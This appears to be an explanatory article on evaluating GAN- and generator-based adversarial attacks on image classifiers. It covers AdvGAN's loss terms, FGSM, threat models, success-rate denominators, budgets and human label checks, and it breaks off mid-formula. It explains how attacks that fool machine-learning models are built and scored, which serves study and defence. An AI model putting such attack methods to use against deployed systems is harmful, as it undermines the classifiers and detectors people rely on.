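# How GAN-based adversarial attacks are evaluated: success rates, datasets, defences and real-world systems

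## What is a GAN-based adversarial attack, and what must its evaluation measure?

A GAN-based adversarial attack makes a machine-learning model err by feeding it inputs that a generator has produced for that purpose. The generator is a neural network from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. It may produce a photograph with faintly altered pixels, a list of a malicious program's features, or a record of network traffic. Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2017. They compare the attacks by how often they succeed, on which data, against which defences, and sometimes on systems in real use.

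### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input made or altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the input's true meaning stays the same. For example, a classifier might label a picture "ostrich" when any human viewer would still see a bus. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model's training data or parameters.

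Why such small changes work was a puzzle at first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs little more than arithmetic. Take a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Now shift every value by a tiny amount ε, each in whichever direction raises the total. If the weights have an average size of m, the total moves by ε·m·n. The shift ε can stay too small to see, while n is very large: a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values. Deep networks are not linear, but the three argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their fast gradient sign method finds, for each pixel, the direction that increases the model's error and moves the pixel by ε that way:

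change = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error of a model with parameters θ on input x with correct label y. With ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the method changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, a much larger ε of 0.25 (where black is 0 and white is 1) raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

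A single gradient step is crude, so an iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran such attacks for 10 steps per image when any wrong answer counted as a success, and for 300 when the attack had to produce a particular one. The whole process must be repeated for each new image.

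### From GANs to AdvGAN

A trained generator moves the work to an earlier stage. In an ordinary GAN, the generator G turns random numbers z into, say, an image. The discriminator D receives an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one quantity, where E stands for an average over the data or the random numbers:

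E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training adjusts D to raise this value and G to lower it. In theory the process ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D can do no better than output 1/2 everywhere. This training does not aim to mislead a classifier, so an attack has to add that goal.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added it in a system called AdvGAN. It is history by now, but its design remains a clear one to learn from. Training runs as follows. The generator receives a real image x, where an ordinary GAN would supply random numbers, and outputs a change G(x) of the same shape. Adding the two gives the candidate adversarial example x + G(x). This candidate then goes to two other networks. The discriminator scores it against real images of the original class. The victim model f, which is the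 model the attacker wants to fool, classifies it. Both results flow back into the generator's parameters, together with a penalty on the size of the change. The full objective is

L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

and α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

L_adv is the loss term that trains the generator to fool the victim model. For a chosen wrong class t, it is the victim's loss on x + G(x) with t as the label, so it falls as the victim's prediction moves towards t. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a variant that subtracts the score of t from the highest score among the other classes, with a minimum of zero. This variant therefore stops influencing the generator once t has the highest score, however small the margin.

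L_GAN is the GAN quantity from above with x + G(x) in place of G(z). It pushes the altered image to look like real images of its class. L_hinge equals max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), where ‖G(x)‖₂ is the overall length of the change and c is a bound the user picks. L_hinge is zero up to c and grows beyond it, so it discourages larger changes but doesn't prevent them. For their comparisons, Xiao and colleagues also held every attack to a fixed cap on the change to any single pixel.

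On MNIST, under the same cap, L_adv with a plain penalty on the length of the change reached an attack success rate of 86.2%. Replacing that penalty with L_hinge gave 91.1%, and the full objective with the discriminator gave 98.3%. The discriminator appears to add seven points of success, which is slightly odd because it is there for realism. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a generator on a "fooling" loss alone and got worse results when they added a discriminator's loss. Their classification experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and they tried the extra loss on a generator that turns random noise into one fixed pattern for all images. The two findings need not conflict, but they mean that an evaluation should measure whether a discriminator strengthens an attack instead of assuming it does.

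### What counts as GAN-based

That second system has a generator and no discriminator, so strictly it is not a GAN, but researchers use the term loosely. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) cites it as the model example of "GAN-based attacks". *NAG* (2017), another GAN-like design, replaces the discriminator with the classifier under attack and trains only the generator. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of "generative modeling" attacks in the same way. The "generation-based" class in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also includes an attack built on a diffusion model, a different type of image generator. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), a survey of GAN-based attacks and countermeasures, also covers threats to privacy, which have nothing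 to do with misclassification.

Unlike a discriminator, a frozen classifier does not train during the attack or estimate whether an image looks real. A system without a discriminator therefore needs another constraint, usually the cap on the change, to keep its output close to a natural image. "Generator-based attack" is the safer name for the whole group, with "GAN-based" reserved for attacks that train a discriminator.

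### Three uses of a generator

AdvGAN and most related attacks add a bounded change to a real input. These attacks are the easiest to evaluate because the original image is available and labelled, and evaluators can compute its distance from the altered version.

A generator can also synthesise a whole new input. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) first trained a normal GAN to draw an image of a requested class from random noise. They then trained a copy of its generator further, so that the victim mislabels the image while it stays close to what the original generator would have drawn from the same noise. In their definitions, a bounded adversarial example must lie within ε of some real image x, and the victim's label f must differ from the label o of an "oracle" that is always right. A synthesised example only has to meet the second condition. Since no such oracle exists, the class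 the generator was asked to draw is used instead, so if a generator asked for a 3 draws something closer to an 8, the victim's answer "8" counts as a success for the attack. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018), which also produces images from scratch, acknowledges that their quality depends heavily on the underlying GAN and may fall short of what small changes to real images achieve.

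In the remaining use, GANs generate feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a detector reads, instead of images. MalGAN does this for malware and IDSGAN for network traffic. Images suit gradient methods because, as NIST notes, their values are continuous. A program's features often are not, and a change that looks harmless in the list may not correspond to any working program. An attack that succeeds in feature space (the numbers) may therefore fail in problem space (the actual file or traffic that has to produce those numbers).

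### Access and goals

A success rate means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and wants.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim model throughout. NIST's definition includes knowledge of the training data and, if the evaluation covers a defence, knowledge of that defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may be able to query it. NIST calls an attack gray-box when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

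AdvGAN's main setting fits none of these categories neatly, and Xiao and colleagues coined the term "semi-whitebox" for it. The attacker needs access to the victim model, including its gradients, while training the generator, but not afterwards. The term describes when the attacker has access, whereas NIST's "gray-box" describes how much the attacker knows. A semi-whitebox generator is trained with as much information about the victim as any white-box attack uses, so a high success rate in this setting is no evidence of how well an attacker would do without ever having access to the model.

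Such an attacker needs a surrogate model, which it has access to and can attack in place of the victim. If the resulting examples also fool the victim, they transfer. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, the attacker knows only the victim's training data and never queries the victim. AdvGAN's black-box version instead trains a local copy to match the victim's outputs on ordinary images, and then attacks the copy. In the static form, the copy gets no further training. In the dynamic form, the attacker submits the new adversarial examples from each round of generator training to the victim and uses the victim's outputs to train the copy further. Against a ResNet, a standard type of image network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the static form succeeded 10.3% of the time and the dynamic form 78.5%. Both results are labelled "black-box", but they differ because the dynamic attacker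 could also query the victim during generator training.

An evaluation must also specify the attack's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label t. With ten classes, nine labels satisfy the first condition and one satisfies the second. Poursaeed and colleagues also distinguish between changes that depend on the image and universal ones, which apply a single fixed pattern that has to work on nearly every image. They call the targeted universal case the most challenging, since one pattern must make the model give nearly every image the same label.

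### What a trained generator adds to the problem

An iterative attack can be run directly on an image and a model, whereas a generator must first be trained, so its success rate depends on how well that training went.

The generator in a GAN-based attack has its own training data. Li and colleagues point out that generative methods often need additional data, which the other attacks in their benchmark do not. An evaluator has to know which images the generator trained on, whether the test images come from the same source, and whether a real attacker could have collected the training images. *AI-GAN* (2020) criticises most earlier GAN-based work for testing only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

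*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) shows the additional testing this calls for. It presents Tricker, a reusable attack on detectors of AI-generated images. Tricker trains on fakes from a particular image generator, so it might work only on fakes from that generator. The paper therefore trains it on fakes from one source and attacks fakes from another. In most cases the detectors' recall, the share of fakes they catch, still fell substantially. According to the paper, this experiment would be meaningless for attacks that optimise each image separately, because they have no training source to leave out.

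A GAN-based attack has to train its generator before it can produce adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN produces 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. They acknowledge the extra training time but leave it out of this comparison. Whether a generator is faster overall depends on how many inputs the attacker means to alter and which attack it is compared with. If training took a hypothetical hour, AdvGAN would make up that time within about 330 images against the optimisation-based attack, but would need at least 60 million against the fast gradient sign method. The number of target classes matters as well. As AdvGAN's equations are written, the generator receives only the image x, so it can't be told to aim at a different class, and each new target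 would need its own training run.

The last complication is that training a generator fixes its victim or surrogate. An evaluator can rerun an iterative attack with another surrogate, but has to retrain a generator. Li and colleagues, for example, ran many of their iterative attacks from ten surrogates but compared the generator-based methods from only one, a ResNet-152. They also found that their improvements to iterative attacks could not be directly added to a generator. Similarly, if the victim's owner installs a defence after the generator is trained, the generator's failure is weak evidence of what a retrained one could do.

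### One table, four questions

Suppose a paper proposes a new generator-based attack and prints these success rates. The figures are invented.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary model | CIFAR-10, defended model | Commercial image service |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generator-based attack | 96% | 18% | 41% |
| Iterative attack | 99% | 14% | 33% |

A 96% success rate might be a share of all test images, including those the model already got wrong before the attack, or only of those it got right. Success might mean causing any wrong answer or a specific one chosen by the attacker, and the permitted change to the image might be invisible or obvious.

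The 96% result on CIFAR-10 does not show how the generator would perform on large photographs from a thousand classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of very small pictures, and the generator may have trained on the same dataset.

How to interpret the 18% and 14% depends on whether the attacker knew about the defence. If both attacks targeted the undefended model and were then tested on the defended one, the figures apply only to attackers who did not know about the defence. Both figures could rise, and their order could change, if the attacker retrained the generator and reran the iterative attack to account for the defence.

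To interpret the 41% against the commercial service, a reader also needs to know how the attack was tested. It may have taken a handful of queries or a great many, and the service may since have replaced its model. The images may have been uploaded directly as files, or printed and photographed first. For a malware version of the same table, the reader would need to know whether anyone built the altered program and checked that it still ran.

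## What does an attack success rate count?

Every percentage in that invented table is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Papers differ in what they count as a success and as an attempt, sometimes even when they give the same formula.

### The formulas

Suppose an evaluator attacks N images. The victim model f receives the altered version x′ of each image, and y is the image's correct label. Three of the usual measures are then simple counts:

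untargeted ASR = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y) / N

targeted ASR = (number of images with f(x′) = t) / N

accuracy under attack = (number of images with f(x′) = y) / N

Here t is again the attacker's chosen label. Over the same images, untargeted ASR and accuracy under attack add up to 100%, so an accuracy of 93% means a success rate of 7%. Targeted ASR and accuracy need not add up to 100%, because targeted ASR doesn't count errors other than t.

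Some papers count a change of answer instead of a wrong answer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) defines an example as adversarial when f(x′) differs from f(x), the model's answer to the unaltered image. It requires the model to have classified x correctly, and for such images the two definitions agree. They can differ on images that the model got wrong before the attack. If it labels a bus "lorry" both before and after, the attack succeeds when wrong answers are counted but fails when changes are counted. The paper also uses "targeted" transfer in an unusual sense, to mean that the surrogate and the victim give the altered image the same wrong label, even if nobody chose that label in advance.

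Another measure applies only to transfer attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, define it as

normalised transfer ASR = transfer ASR on the victim / white-box ASR on the victim

where the bottom half is the rate that the same attack reaches with full access to that victim. The division is meant to allow for victims that are hard to attack by any route. One of their tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack, on classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples so as to resist them. Examples made on a ConvNeXt network fooled a ResNet-50 6.8% of the time, while examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled the ConvNeXt only 1.4% of the time. That is nearly a fivefold gap. But even with full access, PGD fooled the ResNet-50 in 32.2% of cases and the ConvNeXt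 in 14.2%. After the division the two rates are 0.21 and 0.10, and the gap is about twofold.

The ratio of transfer success to white-box success is misleading when an attack is weak in the white-box setting. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, fooled the same ResNet-50 from the same ConvNeXt 8.8% of the time, or ten more images out of 500 than PGD. With full access to the ResNet-50, OPS succeeded only 13.4% of the time. Its normalised rate is therefore 0.66, three times that of PGD, mostly because its white-box rate is so low. For a generator-based attack, measuring the white-box rate also requires training a second generator on the victim model, and if that training goes badly, the first generator's normalised rate rises.

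### What the denominator does

Suppose a victim model classifies 600 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. An attack makes the model misclassify 30 of those 600 and leaves the 400 existing errors unchanged.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted ASR over all images | (400 + 30) / 1,000 | 43% |
| Untargeted ASR over images first classified correctly | 30 / 600 | 5% |
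| Loss of accuracy | 60% − 57% | 3 points |

An attack that did nothing at all would score 40% in the first row and zero in the other two. More generally, if a is the victim's accuracy on unaltered images (its clean accuracy) and s is the success rate on the images it first got right, then

ASR over all images = (1 − a) + a·s

as long as the old errors stay errors. A few may not. The alteration can push a wrong answer back to the right one by accident, and the rate over all images may then fall slightly below 1 − a.

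Ordinary errors inflate targeted success rates far less than untargeted ones. If the attacker picks the target t at random from the 999 wrong labels of a thousand-class problem, a victim model that misclassifies 40% of images will predict t by accident in only about 0.04% of cases. With ten classes and the same error rate, the figure is 4.4%, which is no longer negligible.

The usual remedy is to test only on the clean-correct subset, the inputs that the models classified correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities* does this in most of its tests, using 500 inputs that every surrogate and every victim in the comparison classified correctly. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks uses the same formula for untargeted attacks, but applies it to 1,000 images and describes no such filter. So a reader can't learn the denominator from the formula alone and has to check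 which images were included.

When a comparison keeps only the images that every model classifies correctly, each added model can only shrink the set, and a weak model removes many images. The remaining images are easy for all the models to classify and may well be harder to attack than average. Two papers that both report results on "clean-correct" images may therefore have used quite different sets.

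An average over several victims also depends on whether it includes the surrogate, the model the attack used to make its examples. The benchmark's average for I-FGSM, which is the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps, is 27.7%, including 99.6% success on the surrogate, a ResNet-50. Without the surrogate, the average over the other twelve models and defences is 21.7%. The averages in *Shared Vulnerabilities* leave the surrogate out.

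### Ordinary errors in a 2026 benchmark

One of the benchmark's victim models is adversarially trained, and the attacks' results against it look odd compared with their results against an undefended vision transformer (ViT). All the attacks below except I-FGSM belong to the benchmark's generation-based class.

| Attack | Goal | Undefended ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | untargeted | 7.5% | 39.7% |
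| ADA | untargeted | 18.1% | 38.4% |
| FAP | untargeted | 16.0% | 41.8% |
| LTP | untargeted | 53.5% | 41.1% |
| DiffAttack | untargeted | 30.7% | 45.7% |
| TTP | targeted | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D | targeted | 32.5% | 0.2% |
| AIM | targeted | 12.2% | 0.1% |

Taken literally, the I-FGSM row means the defended model is five times as easy to fool as the undefended one. Untargeted rates against the ViT range from 7.5% to 53.5%, but those against the defended model vary little. The seven untargeted generation-based attacks all fall between 38.4% and 45.7%. Plain I-FGSM falls in the same range, although it has no generator and transfers poorly elsewhere in the benchmark.

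The defended model probably misclassifies well over a third of these images without any attack. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues do not give the model's clean accuracy. If ADA, which has the lowest success rate, corrected few of the model's existing errors by accident, the error rate without an attack can't be much above 38.4%. If that error rate is 38%, the formula above gives a success rate on initially correct images of about 3% for I-FGSM, 6% for FAP and 12% for DiffAttack. If it is 35%, the three rates are about 7%, 10% and 16%. The estimates are sensitive to the model's clean accuracy, which is a good reason for papers to report it.

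The targeted generators' success rates of 0.1% to 0.2% fit this reading, because ordinary errors seldom land on a chosen label. They don't prove it, because targeted attacks are harder anyway and these generators are different from the untargeted ones.

FAP, which appears in both papers, provides better evidence. On clean-correct images in *Shared Vulnerabilities*, FAP examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.6% of the time, and PGD examples did so 0.4% of the time. The difference in denominator can't explain the whole gap between 0.6% and the benchmark's 41.8%, because the papers also used different defended models and the benchmark allowed changes four times as large to each pixel. Still, a raw rate near 40% against a defended model is compatible with an attack that does very little.

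Some attacks score well above the floor. OPS reaches 60.9% against the same defended model, so it must be causing many new errors. But CDTP and LTP, both generator-based, score 42.1% and 41.1%, a difference of ten images, which is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

The AdvGAN paper also omits the clean accuracy of its defended models. Against a ResNet on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report 16.0% success after single-step adversarial training and 29.5% after iterative adversarial training. The success rates of the two other attacks in their comparison also rose, by almost ten points each. All three rates could have risen because the iteratively trained model was less accurate, but readers can't check this without the clean accuracy. It is also unclear whether these rates are for targeted attacks. Xiao and colleagues say they will focus on targeted attacks, and if these rates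 are targeted, ordinary errors could explain only a small part of the increase.

### An accuracy that looks like a success rate

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports that the attack came first in a public contest "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the accuracy of the attacked model, not the attack's success rate, so lower is better for the attacker.

For the *MNIST Challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the architecture and training code of an adversarially trained digit classifier but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers ran the secret network on these images and ranked the entries by how low its accuracy fell. Against AdvGAN, the network classified 92.76% of the images correctly and 7.24%, or 724 images, incorrectly. Its accuracy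 was 93.54% against the runner-up, which used PGD on three separately trained copies of the network.

The network would have made some of the 724 errors without AdvGAN. The leaderboard doesn't list its accuracy on unaltered digits, but the weakest black-box entry left it at 97.79%. Unless that entry accidentally corrected some errors, the network misclassifies at most 2.21% of unaltered digits, so AdvGAN raised the error rate by at least five percentage points.

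The paper's other figure, 88.93%, is the accuracy of a second network, whose weights were public, under a semi-white-box attack. That network misclassified 11.07% of images. The error rates under both attacks are far below the 98.3% success rate that AdvGAN reached on MNIST against an undefended model.

AdvGAN still tops the black-box leaderboard, but that leaderboard closed to entries on 15 October 2017, so no later attack could displace it. Four days after it closed, Madry and colleagues released the secret weights, and they then opened a white-box leaderboard for the same network. The best white-box entry, from August 2021, reduces the network's accuracy to 88.00%. All submissions ended in May 2022. AdvGAN's 88.93% doesn't belong on the white-box leaderboard because it was measured on the other network.

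### How many images are enough?

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on 100 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set and reported 100% targeted success. If the generator's true success rate on such images is p, the chance of 100 successes in 100 attempts is p¹⁰⁰. At p = 96.4% that chance is 2.5%, so 96.4% is the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. A generator that fails on one image in 30 would still get a perfect score in about 3% of such tests.

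Away from 0% and 100%, a common approximation for the margin on either side is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / N)

A success rate of 75% on 1,000 images carries a margin of about 2.7 points either way. On the MNIST challenge's 10,000 images, the margin around AdvGAN's 7.24% is about half a point. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, the success rates of 0.4% and 0.6% against the defended ResNet-50 are two and three images out of 500. The 95% interval for two in 500 runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so these results support the conclusion that success is rare, but they can't show which attack is better.

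Comparing two attacks on the same images needs a different calculation, because only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds help show which is better. Attack A might succeed on ten more images than attack B out of 1,000. If A succeeds on every image that B does, plus ten others, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. But if A alone succeeds on 105 images and B alone on 95, luck easily explains it. The two success rates can be the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case applies from the rates alone. They could if the paper published the outcome for each image.

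### Training runs and repeated attempts

These intervals account only for the random choice of test images. Training is also random, because it starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so a second run produces a different generator. Testing the first generator on more images measures its success rate more precisely but doesn't show how well the second would do.

Suppose five runs of the same recipe reach 70%, 74%, 75%, 78% and 83%. The mean is 76%, with a 95% margin of about six points due to the spread between runs. That is more than twice the margin from using 1,000 test images, and a larger test set can't shrink it. A paper that trained five generators and reported only the best would give 83%. The 2026 benchmark gives one number for each attack and victim, without a confidence interval or the spread between runs, so readers can't tell whether a generator scored higher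 because its method is better or because its run was lucky.

An iterative attack's success rate also depends on how many random starting points it uses. On the white-box MNIST leaderboard, one run of PGD with 100 steps leaves the network at 92.52% accuracy. With 50 random restarts, where an image counts as fooled if any of the 50 starting points leads to an error, accuracy drops to 89.62%. The same method therefore fools 290 more images.

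They also show that repeated attempts are far from independent. If each start had a separate 7.48% chance on every image, 50 starts would fool about 98% of the images. They actually fool 10.4%, so every start fails on most images, and some starts succeed on a small group. Multiplying up a single-attempt rate is therefore a poor way to forecast a persistent attacker's success.

Restarts are fair in a white-box test, since the attacker can check each result on the victim, but both attacks in a comparison need the same number. Xiao and colleagues report that the public network's accuracy was 93.66% under PGD and 88.93% under AdvGAN, which puts AdvGAN ahead by almost five points. They don't specify how many restarts PGD had. On the secret network, 50 restarts lowered accuracy by about three points, so part of AdvGAN's lead may be due to the number of tries. Counting an attack as successful if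 any restart works is harder to justify in a transfer attack, because an attacker without access to the victim can't tell which of 50 candidates works and would have to submit them all.

### Predicting a single success

A success rate is measured over many images, but an attacker may need one particular image to work the first time. Katzir and Elovici argue that this difference has led researchers to exaggerate the threat from transfer. For example, they expect an attacker with an 80% chance of getting past an airport's face recognition system to stay away because of the 20% chance of being detected.

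Their reasoning starts from decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate the regions where a model gives different answers. An example made on a surrogate transfers exactly when the original and altered images also lie on opposite sides of a boundary in the victim model. The position of that boundary depends on the training data, the training algorithm and the model's random initial weights. An attacker might learn the data and the algorithm but has no control over the initial weights.

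To measure how much those starting weights matter, they gave the attacker the victims' architecture, training algorithm and data. They used these to train a surrogate on MNIST, then made 100 different adversarial examples for each of 1,000 test images, 100,000 in total. Then they trained 100 victims the same way as the surrogate, changing only the starting weights, and recorded the share of victims that each example fooled.

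That share depended much more on the original image than on how it was altered. For untargeted transfer, its standard deviation was 0.18 across all the examples but averaged only 0.02 among the 100 made from the same image. A hundred altered versions of one digit are therefore far from a hundred independent tests, and the effective sample size is closer to 1,000 than to 100,000. Because the choice of images matters so much, Katzir and Elovici warn that transfer rates between the same two models can differ vastly from one test set to another.

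They conclude that predicting the transfer of a given example is "practically impossible" without the victim's parameters. The experiment supports them if prediction means certainty. But if some images transfer much more readily than others, an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training data can train many copies, measure which images do best and start from those. That improves the odds without guaranteeing success, which wouldn't help an attacker at the airport but might be enough for one who can fail with little consequence and try again. The examples in this experiment were also borderline by design, because the attack method moves along the surrogate's boundary and stops very close to it. A generator whose loss keeps rewarding a wider margin would go further past the boundary, so its examples may transfer more consistently across victims. Testing that would take the same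 100 victims and several separately trained generators.

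## How large may the change be, and does the input keep its meaning?

A success rate only means something if the altered input still shows what the original showed. Otherwise an attacker could swap a photograph of a bus for one of an ostrich and count the classifier's correct answer as an error. Most evaluations prevent this with a perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. Attacks that draw a whole new input have no original to measure a change from, so people have to check what the result shows. (For malware, the matching check is whether the altered program still runs.)

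### Budgets

There are two common ways to measure the size of a change. If δ lists the change to every value in an image, then

L∞ size = max |δᵢ|

L2 size = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L∞ size is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 size is the overall length of the change. Suppose a colour photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes its three colour values by 1 each, so the L∞ size is 1 and the L2 size is √3, or about 1.7. If every value in the picture shifts by 8/255 instead, which is eight of the steps that an ordinary image file can record, the L∞ size is only about 0.03, but the L2 size is about 12.

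Li and colleagues run their benchmark with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and again with an L2 budget of 5. The white pixel exceeds the L∞ budget but is well within the L2 budget, and the reverse is true of the faint shift. A success rate under one budget therefore can't be converted into a rate under the other.

The L∞ budget is the more common one in this field, and its usual size depends on the dataset. Xiao and colleagues allowed 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while ImageNet papers use 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one, and changes of that size are easy to see. But people can still read the digits, because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. A budget of 0.3 keeps black pixels at or below 0.3 and white pixels at or above 0.7.

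### What a larger budget buys

Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks under several budgets in *Shared Vulnerabilities*. The table gives the average success rates of five of these attacks against three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with examples made on a ResNet-50. FAP is the generator-based attack in the group.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
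| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

A paper could truthfully report OPS at 72% or at 14%, depending on the budget. The ranking can change too, since BFA is slightly ahead of AWT at 16/255 but slightly behind it at 4/255. A large budget can also make defences impossible to rank, because the attack always succeeds. In another experiment, the same group attacked a classifier on its own and with each of eight purifiers, which try to clean an image before it is classified. The average success rate was 80.4% at 4/255 and 98.8% at 8/255. At 16/255 the attack succeeded on every image against all nine systems.

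Wang and colleagues go further and argue that untargeted success at 16/255 may not be evidence of a shared weakness. A change that large may damage the image so much that many models fail on it, as they might on a badly scratched photograph, even if the attack has found no weakness they share.

Their main evidence comes from changing the surrogate. PGD examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other classifiers 6.2% of the time. PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time under the same budget. That rate is higher than even that of OPS, although PGD was not designed specifically for transfer. They also point to the drop at 4/255, where the attacks had not stopped working altogether, since they still fooled their own surrogate at least 94% of the time.

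These results show that the rate depends heavily on the surrogate and the budget, but they don't establish that general damage is the cause. If a change of 16/255 were enough to ruin an image, PGD from the ResNet-50 should have ruined it too, yet the victims still classified almost 94% of those images correctly. A smaller budget weakens a genuine attack as well as a destructive one, so the drop at 4/255 fits both explanations. As a control, the evaluators could add random noise of the same size and texture, or apply the change made for one image to another. If the victims failed about as often as they did under the attack, general damage would be the better explanation.

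The proposed remedies are still sensible. The main one is to run untargeted attacks at 4/255, where there is less room for damage to the input. The other is to keep 16/255 but require a particular wrong label, which errors caused by damage, like ordinary errors, will rarely match. OPS still succeeds 11.7% of the time on this second test, which is much better evidence of a real shared weakness than its 71.9% success rate. No other attack in the study gets above 1.6%. When the two remedies are combined, as targeted attacks at 4/255, even OPS succeeds only 0.3% of the time, and the study advises against using that as the main test.

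To test a trained generator under a smaller budget, evaluators can either cut its output down to the new cap or retrain it under that cap. Cutting the output down takes less computation but may understate what the method can do, so evaluators should report which option they used.

### Attacks that draw the whole input

When a GAN generates an image from random noise, researchers usually take a shortcut and treat the requested class as the true label. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) instead asked people to label the images.

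Their attack leaves a trained GAN unchanged and searches for random inputs that produce images the victim misclassifies. A second classifier, trained along with the GAN, must assign each image to the intended class. This doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its meaning, because, as Wang and colleagues note in the AT-GAN paper, an image can pass this check and still not look real to a person.

Song and colleagues sent each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers could choose any of the possible labels, or "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or fitted no class. The majority vote became the true label. Song and colleagues tested the procedure on real MNIST digits, and the votes matched the known labels 99.6% of the time.

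Song and colleagues then made 1,000 images per digit against each of two classifiers with certified defences, which prove that, for certain images, no change within a set budget can alter the classifier's answer. The workers' vote matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. They call these success rates, but the rates leave out failed searches, because every image had already fooled the classifier before the workers saw it. The results do not contradict the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images.

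Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, showed how much can go wrong without a check that images show the intended digit. They trained a GAN to draw digits, then fine-tuned its generator to fool a certified classifier. They also tested the GAN before fine-tuning, keeping only the images that the classifier labelled as a digit other than the intended one or, for targeted attacks, as the chosen wrong digit. Workers agreed with the intended digit in only 66% of the untargeted cases and 58% of the targeted ones, and in the rest the GAN had failed to draw the intended digit.

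This can happen even when the GAN usually draws the right digit. Suppose it draws the wrong digit in 20 of 1,000 images, and the classifier reads those 20 correctly but misreads 39 of the other 980. The 20 also count as classifier errors because the classifier's answers don't match the digits the GAN was meant to draw, so only 39 of the 59 apparent successes, or 66%, are real.

After fine-tuning, the share of matching labels rose to 80% for both kinds of attack, because real errors had become far more common. The remaining fifth of apparent successes were false. AT-GAN's published success rates are calculated on the assumption that no apparent successes are false, which Dunn and colleagues consider unlikely.

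An image can also keep its label but look artificial. When workers saw one real and one generated digit, they picked the generated one as more realistic 24% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Dunn and colleagues count any recognisable image as a valid adversarial example, realistic or not. That is reasonable if the attacker only has to fool a machine, but less so if a person might also see the image.

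Having people check the labels of synthesised images costs money and works best when the images are easy to classify. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces labelled male or female partly because workers find these less ambiguous than CIFAR-10 pictures. The datasets on which people can reliably check synthesised images are therefore simpler than most that a practical attack would involve.

### Image-quality scores

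Many papers use automatic scores, which are cheaper than people. The oldest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(average of δᵢ²)

in decibels, and higher means closer to the original. SSIM compares local patterns in the two images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the features it extracts, so lower is better.

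FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. A network turns each image into a list of features. With μ for the average of these lists, Σ for their covariance (how the features vary together), and r and g for the real and generated sets, *DASH* (2025) gives the formula as

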